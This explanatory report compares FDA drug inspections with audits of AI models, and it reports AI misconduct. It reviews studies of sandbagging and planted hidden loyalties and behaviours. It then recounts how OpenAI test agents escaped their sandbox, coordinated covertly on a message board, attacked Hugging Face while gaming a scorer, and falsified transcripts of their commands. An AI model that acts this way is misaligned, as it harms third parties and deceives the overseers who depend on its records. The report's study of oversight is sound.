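| Training on a correct answer to another task | Fine-tuning | Worked on Cedar, not on Oak |
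| Training the model not to refuse requests | Fine-tuning | No gain on any model |

The probes were the best method of the first phase, but the blue team did not trust them enough to rely on them. Harmless quirks the red team had added, such as double negatives, also triggered the probes. After the game, the researchers tried adding noise to the weights and inspecting the models with sparse autoencoders, but neither method would clearly have won the game for the blue team.

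Fine-tuning was the most effective method, which supports Casper and colleagues' claim that it can reveal abilities a model does not otherwise show. The blue team missed Oak because it ran out of time to train the model on the security exercises. When the researchers later did this training, Oak's score rose by about 35 percentage points. Taylor and colleagues recommend that developers train a model on the tested task before measuring its ability. The tester then need not decide whether the model was sandbagging. An outside examiner would need permission to fine-tune the model, but not necessarily a copy of the weights, since some developers already sell fine-tuning through an API.

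Queries worked better in an earlier trial game, in which the red team made only a token effort to hide the fault. By reading transcripts, the blue team caught one of the two sandbagging models. It moderately suspected the other and accused none of the harmless models. The FDA's records requests were similarly weak against firms that prepared their answers.

The audit of the Yew model shows how much expectations can affect an auditor's judgment. Yew was a copy of a small public model, padded to look larger. Although the blue team had the original for comparison, it still found Yew's mistakes suspicious because it expected a model of that apparent size to do better.

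The game had one blue team, and both sandbagging models came from the same original model, so it cannot give a reliable detection rate for any method.

### Fifty-six models and an automated auditor

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) used an AI agent as the auditor to make up for the shortage of human teams. They planted 14 behaviours, such as flattery, invented citations and a hidden preference for Russia's interests, in copies of Meta's language model Llama 3.3 70B. They planted each behaviour in four ways, making 56 models, and trained the models not to disclose it. The agent, which ran on Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, examined every model 16 times with each set of tools. It made ten guesses at the end of each run, and the run counted as a success if any guess was right.

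| Tool added to ordinary chat | Access needed | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | Queries | 35.5% |
| Transcripts from Petri, an automated testing program | Queries | 30.9% |
| Continuing raw text, with many automatically written prompts | Control over the input format | 58.0% |
| Generating the user's side of the conversation, with many automatically written prompts | Control over the input format | 53.2% |
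| Dictating the start of the model's answer, with many automatically written prompts | Control over the input format | 51.6% |
| Adjusting activations to make the answers more honest | Activations | 22.3% |

None of the tools that used the model's internals matched the best three in the table. They did help the agent on the models that were easiest to audit, succeeding 46.9 per cent of the time on average, compared with 40.2 per cent for ordinary chat. But having the model continue raw text succeeded 86.6 per cent of the time on those models. On the hardest group, no tool of any kind beat ordinary chat by more than about two percentage points.

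Access to a model's internals may not always make an audit better. In one case, an auditing agent found a model's bias against AI regulation in one of 16 runs by ordinary chat, in eight with sparse autoencoders (which require access to the internals), and in 15 with the best query-based tools. An auditor with well-designed queries can therefore do better than one who uses internal tools poorly.

The comparison is less informative about a typical API, however, because the three best tools require the auditor to control the exact format of the input, for instance by writing the first words of the model's reply. A developer may not allow this. An outsider limited to ordinary chat is closer to the 35.5 per cent in the first row, so the developer's choice of API settings could matter as much as access to the weights.

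The benchmark has other limits. The agent did not always use its tools well. For example, it never called the raw-text tool in two-thirds of the runs that offered it. Sheshadri and colleagues expect stronger agents to narrow this gap. They did not test access to the training data or permission to fine-tune the models, the two kinds of access that worked best in the other experiments. All 56 models had a planted behaviour, so the results do not show how often the agent would wrongly flag a harmless model.

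### What the training data added

The FDA found methanol in hand sanitizer because it knew to test for it. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, 2026), auditors had to find a fault without such a clue. Lamerton and Roger trained language models of three sizes to favour one politician. The models encouraged harmful action when a user held extreme views that would benefit the politician, and otherwise behaved normally. They showed the planted behaviour in about 70 per cent of the conversations designed to trigger it.

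The auditors used five kinds of query, including direct questions and prompts that dictated the start of the answer. Lamerton and Roger varied how much the auditors knew in advance. When the auditors did not know which politician the model favoured, they detected the loyalty in none of 3,150 attempts across seven versions of the model, even if they knew what kind of conversation would trigger it. When they knew the politician's name, the highest success rate for any method on any version was 17 per cent. An auditor could in principle try every plausible politician with every plausible trigger, but the number of combinations quickly becomes too large.

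The training data were more informative. Lamerton and Roger mixed the harmful examples with ordinary conversations in three proportions, drew 100 from each mixture, and had another AI model rate how worrying each conversation was.

| Harmful share of the data | Harmful examples expected among 100 | Conversations given the top rating | Of these, actually harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12.5% | 12 or 13 | 7 | 5 |
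| 6.25% | about 6 | 5 | 3 |
| 3.125% | about 3 | 3 | 1 |

The counts are small, and at the lowest share two of the three alarms were false. Even so, one harmful example would give an auditor something specific to investigate, while the queries had produced nothing. This supports Casper and colleagues' claim that auditors can trace problems to the data. Lamerton and Roger acknowledge that an attacker could probably disguise the examples better. They did not test whether methods that use the weights would have found the loyalty.

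### Cases where queries were enough

Queries have worked as well as deeper access on smaller and simpler models. Liu and Yang (2026), in *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, trained eight models on data from a stroke trial to predict patients' outcomes. They then made 24 copies, each with one flaw, such as a risk factor with its effect reversed. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra examined each of the 32 models three times through a tool that returned only predictions. It found the planted flaw in 69 of 72 runs, but the three runs on each model always agreed, so it is fairer to count this as 23 of 24 flawed models.

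Liu and Yang also gave the auditor the weights of two of the unflawed models. With the weights, its descriptions accounted for 95.1 per cent of the variation in those models' predictions, compared with 94.7 per cent without them, so the weights added almost nothing. Liu and Yang reached the same conclusion in an earlier study, *Computation, not weight access* (2026), which used simulated networks of up to 38,401 weights. The auditor's ability to run calculations mattered more than seeing the weights.

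These models are much easier to query thoroughly than a chatbot. Each takes 25 inputs, such as age and blood pressure, which an auditor can vary one at a time to see how the output changes. A language model accepts any text, and the one in AuditBench has about 70 billion weights. Liu and Yang's prompt also named the three kinds of problem to look for. A simple program they wrote to detect those three kinds found all 24 flaws.

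The auditor also raised many false or trivial alarms. It reported at least one problem in 21 of 24 runs on unflawed models. Liu and Yang could check 1,089 of the reported problems, and 60 per cent of those failed a test the researchers had set in advance. Most of the ones that failed were real features of the models but too small to matter. A regulator could check each report with further queries, but this would take time.

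Sun, Nita-Rotaru and Oprea (2026) obtained a similar result with language models in *Localize-and-Detect*. They trained 216 models to insert biased content, such as a particular name, whenever the models performed one type of task. The auditor compared each model with the original it came from, listed the tasks on which the two differed most, and searched the answers for words that only the altered model kept repeating. The method found the biased content in many settings and raised few false alarms on clean models. Looking at internal activations did not locate the affected task any better.

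Sun and colleagues' method needs the original model and the probabilities of the five most likely next words. They call the method black-box, but Casper and colleagues would call access to those probabilities grey-box. An outsider examining a developer's newest model through an ordinary API may have neither the original model nor the probabilities. The auditor also needs a list of tasks that includes the affected one.

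### Which audits need deeper access

Goyal and colleagues tested how the value of access depends on an audit's purpose. In three simulated audits, they varied how far the auditor could see into a model, how many queries the auditor could make, and how large a program it could train to analyse the results.

| Task | Models examined | What helped most |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring how differently a model treats two groups | 1,650 small classifiers | More queries and computing power |
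| Detecting when a developer reports the model's response to a different input | 1,500 small classifiers | Access to the model's internal layers |
| Detecting lies in a model's replies | Four language models | Access to one internal layer, with modest gains from more queries and computing power |

The second task resembles a drug firm sending a regulator the test results of another batch. Casper and colleagues warned that developers could doctor the answers to known tests, and Goyal and colleagues found that access to the internals was decisive in catching this type of deception. The evidence comes from small classifiers, so the effect may be larger or smaller in a large language model.

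For lie detection, most of the benefit came from the first internal layer that the auditor could see. For kinds of lie that the auditor had not trained on, seeing more layers did not always help, but more computing power did. Casper and colleagues were therefore right that some access beyond queries can matter a great deal, but an auditor does not necessarily gain by seeing everything. Goyal and colleagues suggest that a developer who refuses deeper access could sometimes offer more queries or computing power instead. Their results suggest that this trade would work much better in an audit for discrimination than in one for manipulated evidence.

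Other claims from 2024 remain untested in this way. None of the experiments measured how much an audit gains from attacks that use the weights to search for harmful inputs. None compared auditors who had the developer's code, documents, internal test results or a chance to question its staff with auditors who did not. Drug inspectors get much of their evidence from such records and interviews. Taylor and colleagues withheld all information about how the red team had trained its models. Goyal and colleagues say that researchers could extend their method to documentation and logs, but their experiments varied only access to the model, queries and computing power.

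## What API-only oversight of AI developers can and cannot see

An examiner with API-only access to an AI model is in much the same position as an FDA laboratory that found methanol in a hand sanitizer but could not tell how it got there. The examiner can show that a model gives dangerous answers, but usually cannot show what in its training caused them or whether the developer already knew about them.

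Remote drug reviewers had more to work with than API-only overseers, because they saw a firm's records and sometimes spoke to its staff. An AI examiner in their position would have the developer's training records, internal test results and incident reports. The drug regulators' experience therefore applies more directly to overseers who study a developer's documents remotely than to those who can only send queries.

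| | FDA test of a drug sample | FDA records request | API-only access to a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the examiner gets | The product | Documents about the process | The model's outputs |
| Does the result depend on honest records? | No | Yes | No |
| Can it show how a fault arose? | Rarely | Often | Rarely |
| Can the examiner test without the maker knowing? | Yes, by buying the product in a shop | No | Yes, through an ordinary customer account, if the model is on sale |
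| How much can the examiner check? | A few samples from each batch | Whatever the firm sends | Thousands of queries |

A firm can fool a records reviewer with invented test results, but an API-only examiner could rerun a developer's safety tests and might notice that the reported results did not match. Testing through an API is like testing finished drugs, though, and laboratory tests on finished drugs from Intas would not have revealed the torn weighing slips or the undercounted bacteria unless a batch was defective.

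### What carries over from the drug cases

AI developers control what an examiner sees, as drug firms did in remote assessments. They run the servers behind the API, so they decide which version of the model replies, which filters screen the questions and how many questions the examiner may send. They could send the examiner's questions to a better-behaved version, and the examiner would have trouble detecting this.

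Drug firms also knew when a remote reviewer was watching. An AI developer can recognise a regulator's account, log the test questions and train the model on them. An examiner can avoid this by opening an ordinary account, which takes less effort than an unannounced inspection abroad. The model may still recognise that it is being tested. In *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, lists this "evaluation awareness" among the limits of testing only finished models. Drug testing does not have this problem, because a tablet has the same composition in the laboratory as in the shop.

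Until August 2026, European regulators depended on AI developers to offer access, much as the FDA needed a firm's consent for live video. The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic* reports that, in May 2026, OpenAI had offered the European Commission access to its new model, GPT-5.5 Cyber. The Commission had also met Anthropic four or five times about its Mythos model but still could not say whether it would get access. When access is voluntary, regulators see the models that developers are willing to show, so a selection effect is likely.

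### Where the comparison fails

Manufacturers can test only a few tablets from each batch, but an examiner can query a model many times. If a model fails on one question in a thousand, a test of 3,000 questions drawn at random from normal use would miss the fault only about one time in 20.

Repetition is less useful against very rare or hidden faults. If a model fails in one conversation in a million, the same 3,000 questions would almost certainly miss the fault, but the model would fail about 100 times in 100 million conversations. Random questions also won't find a fault that appears only in response to a particular trigger. Lamerton and Roger, for example, failed to find a hidden loyalty in 3,150 attempts.

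A developer can also save copies of a model during training, which lets an examiner test the model as it was months earlier. Factories have no equivalent, so when FDA inspectors reached Global Pharma in February 2023, they could not observe how workers had filled bottles in April 2022. Apollo Research proposes "training-run assessments", in which outsiders study these copies along with the training tasks, the model's attempts at them, the rewards it received and the developer's response to warning signs. In principle, AI examiners could therefore reconstruct a model's history better than drug inspectors can reconstruct a batch's. With ordinary API-only access, however, they usually get only the released version.

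Physical entry matters less in overseeing an AI developer than in inspecting a drug plant, because nearly all the evidence about an AI model is electronic. An overseer with broad permissions could examine that evidence from another country, while one without them may learn little even in the developer's office. The outside investigation of OpenAI in the summer of 2026 is a good example.

### What investigators learned inside OpenAI

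In July 2026, OpenAI tested several models on ExploitGym, a set of exercises in which an AI agent has to break into a program through a specified security flaw. An agent is a model that works on a task by itself and can run commands. Agents escaped the isolated test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

OpenAI then let three outside investigators spend six days at the company. Two came from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, and one from Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), OpenAI gave them more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged, and about 1,300 transcripts of individual agents' work, including their written reasoning. The investigators also spoke to nine OpenAI researchers.

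OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart, but about 1,200 of them communicated by creating folders in a shared software store, which they used as a message board, and about 700 joined the attack. Many had impossible tasks, because an estimated 30 to 40 per cent of the ExploitGym targets cannot be broken into through the intended flaw. These agents looked for ways to trick the automated scorer instead.

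Within hours the agents worked out how to generate the correct answers. But they assumed in their reasoning that the scorer would read their transcripts and reject any improperly obtained answer. OpenAI ran no such check, so the agents could have cheated without attacking anyone.

The transcripts also changed the explanation of the attack. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* relays OpenAI's first account, in which the agents broke in to steal solutions. METR's investigators concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the scorer worked. Better protection of the answers would therefore not have removed the agents' main reason to attack.

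Some of the records were false because the agents had developed a way to show one command in a transcript while running another. At least 96 of the transcripts, about 7 per cent, contained such substitutions. The substitutions METR found were small and obvious tests, but METR could not rule out subtler ones. At Intas an employee destroyed records, but at OpenAI the systems under test altered the record of the test, so an honest developer could hand over false records without knowing it.

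### Inside the building, but dependent on requests

Much like the FDA's records reviewers, METR's investigators had to ask for data because they could not search OpenAI's systems themselves. For their first two visits, OpenAI selected about 285 transcripts by searching for signs of the intrusion. After METR reported that this set was incomplete, OpenAI invited the investigators back and supplied a broader set of 1,196. If they had stopped after the two days originally planned, they would have seen only about a fifth of the transcripts they eventually read, in a sample that favoured agents involved in the attack.

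Having two sets of records helped the investigators check for gaps. They drew 100 messages at random from the board and looked for the agent that had written each one. From this they estimated that the agents in their transcripts accounted for well over 95 per cent of the board's activity. Talking to staff also helped. The investigators had thought "PHASEONE" in the messages was a project stage, and learned only on their third visit that it was an agent's name. FDA investigators and drug firms had wanted live contact during records reviews for the same reason.

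OpenAI also set the limits of the inquiry. It agreed to seven questions about the period from 26 June to 13 July and could remove any non-public information from the published report. It allowed only 30 quotations from the agents' reasoning and removed some context about how the main model was trained. METR states that, apart from cases noted in the text, the cuts removed nothing important to its conclusions. A commenter on the LessWrong forum's copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* called the terms extremely restrictive and wanted the access and editorial independence of the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American plane crashes.

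The volume of data also weakened the findings. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, the small pieces of text that a model processes, so the investigators relied on agents running GPT-5.6 Sol to read them. These agents made mistakes that the investigators did not catch for some time. The same model had also taken part in the attack, and METR could not rule out that it had misled the investigators. The basic account of the message board and the attack is fairly reliable because the investigators could check messages against transcripts, but their account of the motives of the agents under investigation depends more on which passages GPT-5.6 Sol selected.

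### What queries could have shown

An outsider querying OpenAI's released models in July would not have discovered the attack. METR attributes about 95 per cent of the agents involved to a research model that OpenAI never meant to release. Customers could not query that model. METR's investigators could not query it either, because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it after the incident.

GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for the other 5 per cent. The model was publicly available, but OpenAI had switched off its cybersecurity filters for the tests. METR thought the filters would probably have blocked many of the agents' actions. OpenAI similarly claims in its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* that the safeguards on its commercial products would have detected the activity as unsafe. If that is right, a tester using the public API would have seen a safer system than the one that caused the damage.

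An examiner might have learned something about GPT-5.6 Sol's tendencies through the API by giving it an impossible task and watching whether it cheated. To see the agents cooperate, the examiner would also have had to run many of them at once, with a shared store where they could leave messages, and few testers would have thought to do this before July. Now that METR has described what happened, other examiners can test for it, so evidence from inside a developer can improve later API tests.

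Apollo Research goes further, arguing that tests of a finished model could not have caught the incident because it arose much earlier in development. This is correct about the attack but too strong about the tendency to cheat. Apollo also had an interest in making this argument because it was preparing to work as an evaluator inside AI companies.

API queries could not have shown how OpenAI had handled earlier warnings. Its agents had been using unauthorised message boards in training since May. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed several signs that its models were exploiting security flaws and breaking out of test environments, and failed to act on them. A drug inspector would treat this as a failure to investigate deviations, as when Intas logged lost documents but mostly did not follow up. METR's agreed questions did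 not cover OpenAI's earlier conduct, so the public account of it comes from OpenAI.

### The case for API-only access

Cost is one advantage of API-only access. METR's investigators used about $400,000 worth of free API credits in six days to study one week of activity at one company, while most routine tests through an API cost far less. An examiner can also apply the same test to every model on the market.

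A related problem is that there may be too few insiders. In October 2026, Anthropic gave six METR researchers access similar to its employees'. Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* quotes Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs as saying that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab". He expected them to spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents. API queries could help AI overseers decide where to send their few insiders, much as the FDA used records requests to decide which plants needed an inspection.

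Oversight through an API also keeps a model's weights with the developer. Stealing weights, unlike stealing a sample of a drug, gives a thief the whole product, and the thief can then strip out its safeguards. Every regulator that holds a copy is another target. When journalists asked the European Commission in May how it would secure access to powerful cybersecurity models, its spokesperson gave no specifics. The risk of theft is an argument against handing over copies more than against deeper access, because a developer can let outsiders study a model's internals on its own servers, as Casper and colleagues proposed.

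A developer that shares trade secrets with an evaluator can reasonably worry that the evaluator will pass them to a competitor, so it asks for the right to edit the evaluator's report. METR's researchers acknowledge that they also considered whether their report might discourage other companies from inviting investigators, and that this influenced some of their drafting decisions. An evaluator who uses only a public API needs no invitation and receives no trade secrets, so the developer has much less influence over what the evaluator publishes.

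For some questions, the API is also the right place to test. *How should evaluators test AI systems as opposed to models*, guidance from Singapore's AI safety institute, recommends reaching a system the way its users do, for instance through an API, so that the test includes its safeguards. This works well for checking whether a product is safe for customers, but much less well for checking whether a developer controls its own laboratory, because the agents that attacked Hugging Face were running without those safeguards.

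### The European Commission's powers

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has had legal power over providers of general-purpose AI models, which can do many kinds of task. Its AI Office enforces the rules. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explains two of the office's powers that resemble the FDA's. Article 91 of the AI Act lets the office demand documents and information. Article 92 lets it evaluate a model itself if that information is insufficient or if its scientific panel warns of a systemic risk, meaning one of large-scale harm. A provider that refuses either can be fined.

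*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), adopted that July, sets out how the Commission's evaluations work. A decision requesting access must specify the access the Commission wants and a deadline. The access may extend beyond an API to source code, weights, the computers that host the model and everything the provider's employees can use. The Commission can also require enough speed and capacity for its tests, and may have the provider switch off logging of the Commission's queries. Outside experts must protect business secrets, and the Commission considers their contracts with AI companies over at least the previous 12 months.

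These rules address several weaknesses of remote drug assessments. Unlike a drug firm asked for live video, a provider cannot lawfully decline, and the Commission rather than the company decides what it needs to see. But the regulation's list covers the model and the systems around it, and does not mention staff interviews. The Commission would have to obtain records of past incidents mainly through Article 91, which leaves the provider to find the right ones.

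So far the Commission has mostly asked for documents. Mätzler, a lawyer who represents providers, dates the first requests to 24 August 2026 in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, while Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. One set of requests concerned safety, security and outside evaluations. Another went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data. Mätzler adds that the AI Office opened a channel for whistleblowers. The channel could matter as much as any technical access, because an employee can tell an overseer which records to ask for.

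*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that in November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many safety incidents they had had and how they had changed their practices. Three advocacy groups, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers urged European leaders to move from requesting information to conducting evaluations. They noted that the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves, so regulators need their own means of checking. As of early December, all publicly known enforcement steps were requests for information.

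### Voluntary access in the United States

American developers have let evaluators in by agreement. In September 2026, Anthropic's and OpenAI's chief executives promised to admit "embedded evaluators", outsiders who work inside a company with nearly the same access as its staff. Later that month, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed a White House accord that commits them to using independent outside auditors. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out that this oversight is voluntary and that the companies keep considerable control over what outsiders examine and publish.

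Anthropic has given METR the broadest access so far. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, relaying a TechCrunch report, says the six researchers have company laptops, office space and roughly the same tools as Anthropic's own risk teams. Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to them freely. The company cannot block METR's reports, though it can ask for cuts in narrow categories such as customer data and model architecture, and METR may disclose what kind of material it cut. At the lowest of Anthropic's three access levels, evaluators do narrow reviews and need the company's permission to publish.

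Anthropic had earlier named the consultancy Accenture as its first embedded evaluator. The choice drew attention because the two companies run a joint business group and Anthropic pays Accenture directly for the work. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. UA.News describes METR as the only evaluator at the highest level, so Accenture's access is unclear.

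OpenAI's arrangement is narrower. On 16 November 2026, it signed agreements with four organisations, including METR, Apollo Research and Goodfire. OpenAI presented the agreements as fulfilling the White House accord. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) welcomes the choice of evaluators but argues that the agreements fall short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged in September.

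In *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo Research says that, for its part of the pilot, six of its staff will spend four months inside OpenAI, with access limited by agreed rules. They will look for signs that models try to undermine human control during training, tests and internal use, and check whether OpenAI could detect such attempts in the models' reasoning. Apollo may publish the conditions and limits of its work, so readers should at least be able to learn what it could not check.

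| Arrangement | Can the developer refuse? | What overseers can get | State in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 91 of the AI Act | Not without risking a fine | Documents and information | In use since August |
| Article 92 of the AI Act | Not without risking a fine | Anything from an API to weights and employee-level access | In force since August |
| White House accord | Yes | An independent outside auditor | Signed by six companies in September |
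| METR at Anthropic | Yes | Access close to that of Anthropic's risk teams | Announced in October |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Yes | Limited access for four months | Announced in November |

The Commission is also considering embedded evaluators. In its *Call for participants*, published on 27 November, it invited experts to an online workshop in January 2027. The topics include how long evaluators should stay, whether they should see training data and incident records, and on what grounds a company may cut or delay a report.
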